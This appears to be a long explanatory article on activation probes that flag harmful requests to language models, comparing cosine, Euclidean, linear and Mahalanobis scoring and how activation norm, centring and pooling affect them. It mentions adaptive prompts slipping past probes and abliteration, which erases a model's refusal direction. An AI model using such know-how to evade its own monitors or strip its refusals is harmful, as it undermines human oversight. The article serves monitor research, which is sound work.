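# Direction or position: the geometry of harmful requests in language-model activations, and what it means for safety monitors

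## What does a monitor read inside a language model?

Activation monitoring is a way to detect harmful requests to a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as Gemini and Claude. As the model processes a request, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Each list is a vector, which has a length and a direction. A monitor uses one or more of these vectors to compute a score for harm. Some monitors use only a vector's direction, while others use its full position, which also depends on its length. This choice affects which requests raise an alarm, and researchers have not settled which approach suits harmful requests better.

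### Why read activations as well as text

An operator can screen for harmful requests by having a second language model read everything that goes into and comes out of the first. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) calls this a text monitor. Text monitors can be precise, but frequent checks add delay and cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) says that a second model about as capable as the first could double the cost of the service.

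An activation monitor, or probe, is a far smaller classifier. Its input is the vectors that the deployed model already computes, so the only extra computation is the probe's own. It can also score every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model processes it, which lets it flag harm partway through an answer.

Google DeepMind has put probes of this kind into Gemini. When Kramár and colleagues tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks, the best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and attackers who adapted their prompts still got through. Error was lowest when the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to a language model. Alfano and colleagues got a stronger result with a probe alone, which caught 93.1% of harmful passages,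 against 72.7% for a text monitor. That probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation. Most monitors in the debate over direction and position are much simpler and score one vector at a time.

A monitor, whether simple or elaborate, consists of a rule that turns activations into a score and a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm.

### From a prompt to one vector

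A language model gives each token of the prompt a starting vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part known as an MLP, which works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step, with some details left out, in roughly this form:

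$$\mathbf{x}^{(l+1)} = \mathbf{x}^{(l)} + \mathbf{a}^{(l)} + \mathbf{m}^{(l)}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{(l)}$ is the token's vector at the start of layer $l$, $\mathbf{a}^{(l)}$ is the attention output, and $\mathbf{m}^{(l)}$ is the MLP output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. The stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing itself. An activation is the state of this stream for one token at one layer.

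Activations have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model used in several of the experiments, has 24 layers and 896 entries per activation. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore produces 480 activations, or about 430,000 numbers. Most simple monitors take one vector as input, so whoever builds one has to choose a layer and reduce its activations, one per token, to a single vector.

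The simplest choice is to use the last token's activation. These models pass information only from left to right, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. The alternative is pooling, which combines the activations of all the tokens. If a two-token prompt has the activations (3, 4) and (1, 6), mean-pooling gives their average, (2, 5), while max-pooling keeps the largest value of each entry and gives (3, 6), which matches neither token's activation. The max-pooled vector also partly reflects the prompt's length, because an additional token can raise an entry but never lower it.

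The input can also be a raw prompt or a request inside a chat template, the format chat models expect. The template is a fixed frame of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The last token of a raw prompt is the final word of the request, while the template ends with a marker that is the same for every request, so any difference in activations there comes from the earlier text. Arditi and colleagues study these closing markers, called post-instruction tokens, to see how the model forms its response. Base models, which have not been trained as chatbots, have no template.

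The "direction of harm" a probe finds depends on these choices. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts in four chat models of about a billion parameters or fewer. On the same templated prompts at the same layer, max-pooling and last-token extraction gave directions 73° apart on average, where 90° would mean they had nothing in common. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the direction a probe finds is specific to the extraction method and need not be the feature the model computes with. Adding the template also improved detection with last-token activations, raising the share of harmful prompts caught from 69% to 91% at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

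### Norm, direction and position

The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the activation *a* = (3, 4) has norm √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing *a* by its norm gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8), which lies on a circle of radius 1. For an activation with 896 entries, the direction lies on the unit sphere. The position of *a* is the original vector, (3, 4).

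Now compare *a* with *b* = (6, 8) and *c* = (4, 3). The vector *b* has the same direction as *a* but twice the norm, 10. The vector *c* has the same norm as *a*, 5, but its direction is about 16° off. So *b* is closer to *a* in angle, but *c* is closer in straight-line distance, at about 1.4 from *a* compared with 5 for *b*. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is higher for *a* and *b* (1) than for *a* and *c* (0.96).

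Many monitors compare a new activation with a centroid, the average of a group of activations. The centroid of *b* and *c* is (5, 5.5), which is closer in direction to *b* than to *c* because *b* is longer. Length can therefore affect a comparison of directions, unless each activation is divided by its norm before averaging.

### Concepts as directions

Researchers care about direction because of a widely held hypothesis that language models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) describes this view: the direction identifies the concept, and the magnitude along that direction indicates its intensity.

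The best-known example is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the centroid of harmless prompts from the centroid of harmful ones in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased the resulting direction from a model's activations, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Permanently removing this direction from a chat model's weights produces an abliterated model. Such models are useful in research on monitors because they show whether activations still separate harmful from harmless prompts once refusal is gone.

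A later study, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal just after it, according to the summary in *Minionese* (2026). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found distinct directions for them. A monitor for harmful requests is therefore not necessarily a monitor for refusal, even when both use the same arithmetic.

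### The prompts

Five public collections supply the prompts for much of the direct evidence. AdvBench has 520 harmful instructions, such as a request to explain step by step how to steal someone's identity. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), its creators wrote 50 by hand and had an uncensored language model produce more like them. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues introduced it in *HarmBench* (2024), partly because most earlier test sets had fewer than 100 unique behaviours. The experiments on activations use its 200 "standard" behaviours, which are short texts with no accompanying document or image. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, in *JailbreakBench* (2024), took 18% of them from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition,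 so a monitor fitted on AdvBench and tested on JailbreakBench is not tested on entirely new material.

The ordinary prompts come from *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a set of 52,000 everyday instructions that a language model wrote, starting from 175 human-written examples. The harmless prompts that sound alarming come from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 handwritten ones, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" and "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, but the activation experiments use only the safe ones.

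A monitor can separate these collections for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. Llorente-Saguer found that final punctuation alone was enough to distinguish AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly, and removed it from every prompt before measuring anything. Other differences are harder to remove. Llorente-Saguer acknowledges that AdvBench prompts probably share a narrow sentence template. Röttger and colleagues wrote every XSTest prompt as a question, whereas AdvBench consists of commands, so a monitor that only distinguished commands from questions would appear to perform very well on that pair. As used in the experiments, all five collections also consist of single, undisguised English requests, which are very different from what an attacker would send.

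### AUROC, and the share caught at 1% false alarms

The results use two measures of a monitor's accuracy. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1. The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, or TPR at 1% FPR, is the share of harmful prompts a monitor flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

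Suppose two monitors each score the same ten prompts, five harmful (H) and five benign (B):

| | Prompts, highest score first | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | H B H H H H B B B B | 0.84 | 1 of 5 |
| Monitor 2 | H H H H B B B B H B | 0.84 | 4 of 5 |

There are 25 ways to pair a harmful prompt with a benign one, and under either monitor the harmful prompt scores higher in 21 of them, which gives 21/25 = 0.84. But Monitor 1 gives one benign prompt a very high score. To keep that prompt from raising an alarm, the operator has to set the threshold so high that four of the five harmful prompts slip under it. Monitor 2 badly misjudges one harmful prompt and catches the rest. (With five benign prompts, a single false alarm is already 20%, so a limit of 1% means none at all.)

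The same thing happens with real systems. ShieldGemma, a nine-billion-parameter safety classifier that reads text, reached an AUROC of 0.94 in Llorente-Saguer's tests but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at 1% FPR. An operator would care more about the 30%, because on a service with a million harmless requests a day, even a 1% FPR means 10,000 false alarms. Developers set different limits on false alarms, and the percentages mean little unless we know which benign prompts were used. Alfano and colleagues allowed alarms on up to 5% of a deliberately difficult set of benign conversations, while *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) used a refusal rate of 0.1% on a large collection of chatbot conversations for a probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

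They also rest on few prompts. Llorente-Saguer's main evaluation has 750 benign prompts, 500 from Alpaca and 250 from XSTest, so 1% is only seven or eight prompts. A few unusual prompts can shift the threshold, and therefore the TPR, while barely changing the AUROC.

### Same direction, different length

The case for ignoring an activation's length starts from the idea that concepts are directions. Llorente-Saguer argues that distance mixes up what a prompt means with how intensely the model represents it, and in standard designs the length also grows with depth as the layers add their outputs. Depth matters less for a monitor that reads one fixed layer, since every prompt has then passed through the same number of layers. Intensity may also be worth measuring, if a strong trace of a harmful concept deserves more alarm than a faint one. But a monitor that ignores length can still detect changes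 in intensity, because an activation mixes many concepts, and strengthening one usually changes the vector's direction as well as its length.

Monitors differ in whether they use an activation's length. The probe of Alfano and colleagues first rescales each activation to a standard size, so it treats (3, 4) and (6, 8) as the same input. The basic linear probe that Kramár and colleagues use for comparison does not rescale activations, so it can distinguish the two. Should a monitor treat two activations alike if they point the same way but differ in length?

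## How do cosine, Euclidean and linear monitors differ?

Most simple monitors use a formula that determines whether an activation's length affects its score, even if their designers never considered length. Nearly all of them start from one or two centroids. Let $x$ be a new activation, $b$ the centroid of a set of benign prompts and $h$ the centroid of a set of harmful ones. The norm, or length, of $x$ is written $\lVert x\rVert$. The dot product $x\cdot b$ multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so (4, 1)·(10, 0) = 40.

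### Four scoring rules

A cosine monitor compares directions. Llorente-Saguer tested a version that needs only benign examples:

$$s_{\cos}(x) = 1 - \frac{x\cdot b}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The score is 0 when $x$ points the same way as the benign centroid and 2 when it points the opposite way. Dividing by $\lVert x\rVert$ makes the score independent of the activation's length. The Euclidean score in the same study is the straight-line distance from $x$ to the centroid, $\lVert x-b\rVert$.

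If harmful examples are also available, a monitor can compare $x$ with both centroids and pick the nearer one. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) describes a similar detector, which sorts harmful and benign training texts into clusters, then compares a new text's cosine distances to the nearest harmful and nearest benign cluster centres. On four benchmarks its AUROC was within 0.017 of a linear classifier's, and it was 1.6 percentage points more accurate on average when both were tested on a dataset they had not been fitted on. But the vectors came from a separate sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into one vector, which Qiu and Li had first fine-tuned with an objective based on cosine similarity. Ordinary chat models are not trained with such an objective, so the result is weak evidence about their activations.

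A linear monitor projects $x$ onto a fixed direction. The simplest choice is the difference of the class means, $d = h - b$, the same arithmetic that gives the refusal direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, puts the projection on a convenient scale, with the midpoint $m = (b+h)/2$ as zero:

$$s_{\text{lin}}(x) = \frac{2\,(x-m)\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

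The benign centroid scores −1 and the harmful one +1. Other linear monitors learn their direction by training, for example with logistic regression, but score new activations the same way.

The Mahalanobis distance is a distance after rescaling by the covariance, a matrix $\Sigma$ that records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together:

$$s_{M}(x) = \sqrt{(x-b)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-b)}$$

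Suppose benign activations have a standard deviation of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. A gap of 4 along the first axis then counts as much as a gap of 1 along the second. This method requires an estimate of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which has about 400,000 distinct numbers for activations with 896 entries. An estimate from 200 prompts has no inverse, so in practice developers simplify the matrix or add a small constant to its diagonal.

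The rules differ in which changes to the activations affect their scores. The table shows the effect of doubling one activation, adding the same vector to every activation (which moves the origin), and stretching one axis for all activations. In the last two cases, we also recompute the centroids and the covariance.

| Score | Double one activation | Move the origin | Stretch an axis |
|---|---|---|---|
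| Cosine to a centroid | unchanged | changes | changes |
| Euclidean distance to a centroid | changes | unchanged | changes |
| Projection onto the difference of means, from the midpoint | changes | unchanged | changes |
| Mahalanobis distance | changes | unchanged | unchanged |

Only cosine ignores length, and only cosine depends on where the origin lies.

### How length enters a distance

Let $r$ be the norm of $x$, $R$ the norm of the centroid and $\theta$ the angle between them. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

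$$\lVert x-b\rVert^2 = x\cdot x - 2\,x\cdot b + b\cdot b = r^2 + R^2 - 2rR\cos\theta.$$

Euclidean distance therefore depends on the angle and both lengths, so a change in one can offset a change in another. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) gives an example. Let $r$ be the activation's norm, $R$ the centroid's norm and $\theta$ the angle between them. If $r = 2R\cos\theta$, the terms $r^2$ and $-2rR\cos\theta$ in the squared distance cancel, and the distance equals $R$ whatever the angle. With a centroid of norm 10, activations with norms 2, 6 and 9 and cosines of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.45 all lie exactly 10 away, although the angle falls from 84° to 63°. A cosine monitor would separate these three activations, which a Euclidean monitor would score the same.

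Something similar happens in real models. Mudarisov and colleagues ran 1,024 passages of web text through six open models and compared the last token's activation at each layer with its activation at the final layer. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the activation kept turning towards its final direction, while its distance from the final activation hardly changed. However, this experiment compared different layers, and norms change a lot from layer to layer. For a monitor at one fixed layer, the effect matters only to the extent that norms differ between prompts.

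The identity also implies that, for a fixed angle, the distance is smallest when $r = R\cos\theta$, which is less than the centroid's norm $R$. An activation at 60° to a centroid of norm 10 is 10 away if it has the same norm, but only 8.7 away if its norm is 5. So a monitor that measures distance from the benign centroid can rate a short activation as safer than one of typical length that points in the same direction.

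### The nearer of two centroids

Let the benign centroid be (10, 0), with norm 10, the harmful centroid be (3, 4), with norm 5, and the new activation be (4, 1).

| Measure | To benign (10, 0) | To harmful (3, 4) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.78 | benign |
| Euclidean distance | 6.1 | 3.2 | harmful |

The activation points almost the same way as the benign centroid, but it is short, so it is closer to the harmful one. If we double it to (8, 2), the cosines stay the same, but the distance becomes 2.8 to the benign centroid and 5.4 to the harmful one, so both rules now classify it as benign.

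The Euclidean verdict comes from a linear rule in disguise. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, showed this for a system that classifies images by their nearest class centroid. When we subtract one squared distance from the other, the term $x\cdot x$ appears in both and cancels:

$$\lVert x-b\rVert^2 - \lVert x-h\rVert^2 = 2\,x\cdot(h-b) + \lVert b\rVert^2 - \lVert h\rVert^2$$

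The right-hand side is a projection onto a fixed vector plus a constant offset, and it is positive when the harmful centroid is nearer. For (4, 1) it comes to −48 + 100 − 25 = 27. Dividing by $\lVert h-b\rVert^2$, which is 65, gives 0.42, exactly the score on Braun's scale. A monitor that compares squared distances to two centroids is thus the same thing as a linear monitor on the difference of means. Euclidean distance becomes a separate kind of monitor when there is only one centroid, because the boundary is then a sphere around it. (It also does so with several centroids per class, as in Qiu and Li's detector, where the boundary is no longer a single plane.)

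Now suppose that the two centroids have the same norm $R$. The offset disappears, and what is left equals

$$2rR\,(\cos\theta_h - \cos\theta_b),$$

where $\theta_h$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles from $x$ to the harmful and the benign centroid. Since $2rR$ is positive, the centroid that is nearer in distance is also nearer in angle, for every input except the zero vector, which has no direction. In the example, shrinking the benign centroid to (5, 0) gives it the same norm as the harmful one. Its distance from (4, 1) drops to 1.4, and the Euclidean verdict changes to benign, in line with cosine.

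Even with equal norms, the two monitors can rank prompts differently, because the Euclidean score still depends on the factor $r$. An activation of norm 10 whose two cosines differ by 0.1 has a Euclidean score of $2R$, while one of norm 2 whose cosines differ by 0.3 has a score of $1.2R$. The Euclidean monitor therefore ranks the first activation higher, even though the cosine difference is larger for the second. AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR depend on the ranking, so they can differ between the two monitors even if both agree on which centroid is nearer for every prompt.

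Differences in scale can also distort comparisons between the rules. Snell and colleagues found that Euclidean distance did much better than cosine on images. *TADAM* (2018) traced the advantage to the small range of cosine values. Multiplying the cosines by a suitable constant before turning them into class probabilities raised accuracy by 14 percentage points on one benchmark, to about the level of Euclidean distance. This scaling cannot change how a finished monitor ranks prompts, but it can affect the results when the scores are used in training, as they were there.

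### Angles depend on the origin

Cosine measures the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is 0.995. The Euclidean distance between them stays at about 1.4.

Activations in many language models contain a large shared vector of this kind. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the activations for each type of token, then took the mean of those averages. The norm of this mean grew from 35 to 379 across the layers in GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 in Gemma-2. In GPT-2's last layer, the distance between the average for a single token type and the overall mean was only about 0.3 times that norm.

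A simplified picture shows what this does to cosines. Suppose every activation is the shared mean, with norm $M$, plus a part of its own with norm $kM$, at right angles to the mean and to every other activation's own part. The cosine between any two activations is then

$$\frac{1}{1+k^2},$$

which is 0.5 for $k = 1$ and 0.92 for $k = 0.3$. Two unrelated activations look nearly parallel because most of each one is the same vector.

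*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) warned that a cosine of 0.95 means little if random pairs average 0.99, and subtracted the average for random pairs as a baseline. Random pairs can have high cosines when all activations share a large offset from the origin, and the size of that offset depends on the model. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found a substantial offset in GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX but a much smaller one in Llama 2. In emotion2vec, a model of emotion in speech, *The False Resonance* (2026) found that random pairs of recordings had cosines between 0.92 and 0.98.

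The shared mean can distort how a cosine monitor ranks prompts, as well as raising the cosines. Higher cosines alone would not harm the monitor, since a threshold of 0.97 works as well as one of 0.5 if the ranking is right. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that when a model has a shared mean, the cosine between mean-pooled vectors rises with the length of the text, whatever its content. Averaging over $n$ tokens leaves the shared part intact, while the tokens' own parts partly cancel and shrink by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. In the simplified picture with $k = 1$, the cosine is 0.5 between two one-token texts and 0.95 between two 20-token texts. A cosine monitor on mean-pooled activations would therefore tend to rate long prompts as closer to the benign centroid than short ones, even if both asked for the same thing.

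The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting the mean from every activation before measuring angles. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that centring lowered the average cosine between cluster centroids from 0.362 to 0.002.

Centring can also change the cosine monitor's classification. In the worked example, the midpoint of the two centroids is (6.5, 2). Subtracting it moves the benign centroid to (3.5, −2), the harmful one to (−3.5, 2) and the new activation to (−2.5, −1). The activation's cosine is now −0.62 with the benign centroid and 0.62 with the harmful one, so the cosine monitor classifies it as harmful, as the Euclidean monitor does. The two monitors always agree when the origin is the midpoint, because the centroids then have equal norms.

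The cosine between two activations depends on the choice of origin. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if $K$ vectors have equal norms after centring on their own mean, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(*K* − 1). For two centroids this is always −1, so finding that a harmful and a benign centroid point in opposite directions from their midpoint is not evidence about harm. A one-class monitor has only benign examples, and centring on their mean moves the benign centroid to the origin, where it has no direction. Such a monitor needs another origin, such as the mean of a broader collection of text, or another reference direction.

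The order of centring and normalising also matters. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) examined unembedding vectors, the weights that turn a model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. It compared their projections onto one fixed vector before and after normalising them to unit length. Normalising alone left almost no correlation between the two sets of projections, but centring first kept it strong. Although these vectors are weights, the same arithmetic applies to activations.

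Llorente-Saguer's cosine formula keeps the original zero point, and there is an argument for doing so. Transformers regularly normalise their activations, and Braun notes that this might encourage them to store features as directions, which rescaling doesn't change. The rescaling is about the original zero point, so the direction measured from there may be closer to what the model uses. The argument for moving the zero point is that a vector shared by every prompt can't help to tell prompts apart. We can't tell from geometry alone which origin is better for detecting harm.

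Whitening goes a step further than centring. It also rescales the space so that the activations vary equally along every axis and their entries are uncorrelated. Euclidean distance in the whitened space is the Mahalanobis distance in the original one. Suppose that both benign and harmful activations have the standard deviations from before, 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The same activation, (4, 1), then gets these results:

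| Coordinates | Cosine to benign / harmful | Verdict | Distance to benign / harmful | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 / 0.78 | benign | 6.1 / 3.2 | harmful |
| Centred on the midpoint | −0.62 / 0.62 | harmful | 6.1 / 3.2 | harmful |
| Centred and whitened | 0.56 / −0.56 | benign | 1.8 / 3.0 | benign |

The last row differs because whitening shrinks the large gap along the first axis, where activations vary a lot. The second axis then determines the result, and the activation is closer to the benign centroid along that axis. An activation's direction therefore depends on the origin and the scale of the axes.

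### What a linear monitor measures

A linear monitor is neither purely angular nor a distance, so a comparison of direction with position has at least three sides. If $w$ is the monitor's direction, scaled to norm 1, and $\varphi$ is the angle between $w$ and $x$, the projection is

$$w\cdot x = r\cos\varphi.$$

Doubling the activation doubles its projection onto $w$, so the projection is not a purely angular score. It is not a distance to a point either, because it ignores any movement at right angles to $w$. In the worked example, the difference of means is (−7, 4), and (4, 7) is at right angles to it. Adding (4, 7) to the activation (4, 1) gives (8, 8) and leaves the linear score at 0.42, but the distance to the harmful centroid doubles to 6.4. The uncentred cosine verdict switches from benign to harmful, because the new activation has a cosine of 0.99 with the harmful centroid and 0.71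 with the benign one. Adding (4, 7) repeatedly would eventually make the activation unlike anything in the training data without changing the linear score.

The activation (20, 0) separates the three kinds of monitor differently. Its cosine with the benign centroid is 1, so a one-class cosine monitor gives it the safest possible score. It is farther from that centroid (10) than the harmful centroid is (8.1), so a one-class Euclidean monitor that flags a typical harmful prompt will flag this activation too. The linear monitor scores it −3.2, far beyond the benign centroid on the safe side. A one-class Mahalanobis monitor with the standard deviations above reverses the Euclidean order, since the distance from the benign centroid becomes 2.5 for (20, 0) and 4.4 for the harmful centroid. Whether (20, 0) should raise an alarm depends on whether unusual activation length is associated with harmful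 requests, which has to be measured.

Linear monitors also differ in the direction they use. Linear discriminant analysis chooses the nearer centroid by Mahalanobis distance, with one covariance for both classes, which gives a linear rule with direction $\Sigma^{-1}(h-b)$. As Braun explains, this matches the difference of means when both classes vary equally in every direction. In the example, the direction changes from (−7, 4) to about (−0.4, 4), which gives the first axis almost no weight, so the classification of (4, 1) changed after whitening.

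Llorente-Saguer fitted angular and linear monitors to real activations from the same labelled prompts in 12 small models and found their directions 73° apart on average. (The gap between the two extraction methods was also 73°, by coincidence.) Part of the difference comes from how the monitors are built. The angular monitor's fit started from the direction of the benign centroid, and its score rises as an activation turns away from the fitted direction. The linear monitor's direction runs from the benign centroid towards the harmful one. In the worked example, those two starting directions are 150° apart. The 73° gap therefore doesn't measure how often the monitors disagree about a prompt. However, dividing activations by their norms would not turn this linear monitor into that angular one, because the two would still measure against different directions.

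## Does the length of an activation say anything about harm?

Three questions about an activation's length, or norm, are easy to confuse: whether it encodes harm, whether it matters to the model, and whether a monitor can safely drop it. Norm clearly matters to the model. It seems not to encode toxicity, the nearest concept to harm that researchers have tested in this way, but they have not run the same test on harmful requests. A monitor might lose nothing by dropping the norm, even though the model uses it.

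### What a layer reads and what it changes

In most current language models, each attention part and each MLP reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, a design known as pre-norm. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use a method called RMSNorm. It divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant, the gain $g_i$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\text{rms}(x)}, \qquad \text{rms}(x) = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{d}},$$

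where $d$ is the number of entries. For (3, 4) the root mean square is 5/√2, or about 3.54, so the result before the gains is (0.85, 1.13). For (6, 8) it is exactly the same. LayerNorm, the older method in GPT-2 and Pythia, first subtracts the average of the entries from each entry and then divides by their standard deviation. It also gives the same result for a vector and its double.

So a layer cannot read the length of an activation. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) the outputs of its attention part and its MLP are essentially

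$$a = \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h)), \qquad m = \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h + a)).$$

But the layer adds both outputs to $h$ itself, which still has its full length. If a layer's total output has norm 5 and is at right angles to the activation, adding it turns an activation of norm 10 by 27°, but one of norm 20 by only 14°. For small changes, the effect on the next layer's normalized input is proportional to 1/rms(x), as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes for the gradients used in training.

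An activation's norm therefore controls how easily later layers can change its direction. If the activations of two prompts have the same direction but different norms at layer 10, their directions will usually differ by layer 20. A cosine monitor at layer 10 can't distinguish them, but one at layer 20 might.

### Growth with depth, and the first token

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives an argument for why norms grow with depth. If every layer adds an independent random vector of norm 1, the squared norms add up on average, so after $L$ layers the stream has a norm of about $\sqrt{L}$. After 25 layers that is 5, and one more vector of norm 1 would turn the stream by only about 11°. To overwrite the stream, a layer has to produce an output about as long as the stream, which makes the stream longer still. Real norms can therefore grow much faster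 than $\sqrt{L}$. In GPT-2 XL they grow by about 4.5% per layer, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers.

Later layers' contributions don't fully keep pace with the growth of the stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle of the model and recovers only in the last few layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) attributes this to the growth in norms, together with weight decay, a training penalty that discourages the large weights later layers would need. But the growth may also be useful. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) studied 16 models from nine families and found that the gains in the normalisation step grow and rotate with depth. They argue that this gives each layer information about its position in the stack.

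Norms also vary a great deal between tokens at the same layer, mostly because of the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces this to one layer that abruptly amplifies the first token's activation, whose direction then hardly depends on the prompt. A few entries in this activation, called massive activations, become several orders of magnitude larger than usual. When the next layers normalise the vector, they get nearly the same result for every prompt. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), this allows the token to become an attention sink, which receives a large share of attention while contributing little information.

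*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a single entry in the first token's activation is 17,536 at layer 8 of a Pythia-410M model. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) gives 15 to 25 as the typical norm of a whole activation in that model's middle layers.

A first token with a very large norm is a problem for pooling. If the first token has a norm of 1,000 and the others have norms of about 20, the mean-pooled activation has a norm of roughly 100 for a 10-token prompt and 50 for a 20-token prompt. Its norm mostly reflects the number of tokens in the prompt, and its direction is mostly that of the first token. Max-pooling also keeps the first token's largest positive entries. Developers can avoid both effects by excluding the first token or by using only the last token.

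### Stretching an activation or turning it

One way to find out whether norm matters to a model is to change it and see what breaks. It is harder to compare this fairly with a change of direction, because a small stretch and a small rotation can move an activation by very different distances. Vardhan and Teja made the distances equal. Multiplying an activation $h$ by $\alpha$ moves it by $|1-\alpha|\,\lVert h\rVert$, while rotating it by an angle $\theta$ moves it by $\lVert h\rVert\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$. Setting both equal to a displacement $\delta$ gives

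$$\alpha = 1 \pm \frac{\delta}{\lVert h\rVert}, \qquad \theta = \arccos\!\left(1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2\lVert h\rVert^2}\right).$$

Displacing an activation of norm 20 by 5 means multiplying it by 0.75 or 1.25, or turning it by 14° in a random direction. Vardhan and Teja made one change or the other to every token's activation at each of layers 8 to 15 in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. They then measured the model's loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. Loss is higher when the model predicts the next token badly.

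| Displacement | Rise in loss from changing length | Rise in loss from changing direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 |

The normal loss was 4.107. At the smallest displacement, changing direction did about 40 times as much damage as changing length. The gap narrowed at larger displacements, as both changes came close to breaking the model. At a displacement of 2, changing direction did 57 times as much damage in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 23 times in the smaller Pythia-410M.

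This is roughly what we would expect from normalisation, which removes a change of scale but not a rotation before the next layer reads the stream. The two kinds of change were also equal in size only where they were first applied. After an initial displacement of 5, the rotated activations were 124 away from their normal positions by the last layer, while the rescaled ones were 39 away.

A grammar test gave the opposite result. Vardhan and Teja used 200 pairs of sentences, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", and the model normally gave the grammatical one a higher probability in 89.5% of pairs. At a displacement of 5, changing direction lowered this by 1.6 percentage points and changing length lowered it by 20.4.

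Vardhan and Teja suggest that norm carries information about sentence structure, because words deeper in a sentence's grammatical tree have slightly longer activations. But the correlation is only 0.142, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in norm. It is also strange that the model still chose the right verb form almost as often after rotation, which raised the loss by 3.757. That increase multiplies perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 43, so the model could barely predict text. The test also covers only one rule of grammar.

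Vardhan and Teja reran the damaged model with the attention outputs from a normal run to see where the damage came from. This undid 28% of the loss from rotation and 15% of the loss from rescaling. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs instead undid 14% of the loss from rotation and 30% of the loss from rescaling. Most of the damage remained unexplained in every case, and the attention result reversed in another model, OPT-1.3B.

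It's unclear how far this applies to the models in most monitoring experiments, which use RMSNorm. The only RMSNorm model that Vardhan and Teja tested was TinyLlama-1.1B, where changing the length did about five times *more* damage to the loss than changing the direction, at a displacement of 2. They suspect that the type of normalisation explains this. But the displacement is an absolute distance, so 2 could be a much larger fraction of the norm in one model than in another. With only one RMSNorm model, we can't separate these explanations.

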